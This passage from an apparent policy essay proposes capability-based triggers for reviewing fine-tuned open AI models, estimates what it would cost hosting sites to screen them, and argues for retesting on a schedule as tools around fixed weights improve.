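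A better trigger would be a gain in dangerous ability, however little computing it took. Officials could ask for a review when a fine-tuned model scores above the threshold but the original didn't, or when its maker deliberately trained it on hacking or dangerous biology. Either test would cover the fine-tuned hacking model in the table, but not a hospital's paperwork assistant or a copy in a different file format.

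Most people who publish a fine-tuned model won't submit it for testing, so the sites that host these models would have to screen them. The sites could screen only models derived from the few that come close to the threshold. If five of these appeared each day, and each needed 100 test runs at $10 per run, screening would cost about $1.8 million a year. A government could reasonably pay for this, but the screening would miss models that people share privately.

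Third, the weights may stay the same while the tools around them improve. A model that failed a hacking test in June might pass it in December with better software and a larger token budget. Because no new weights are released, there would be no developer announcement to trigger a retest. Officials would need to retest on a schedule, perhaps every six months for the most capable open models, and immediately after any serious incident.
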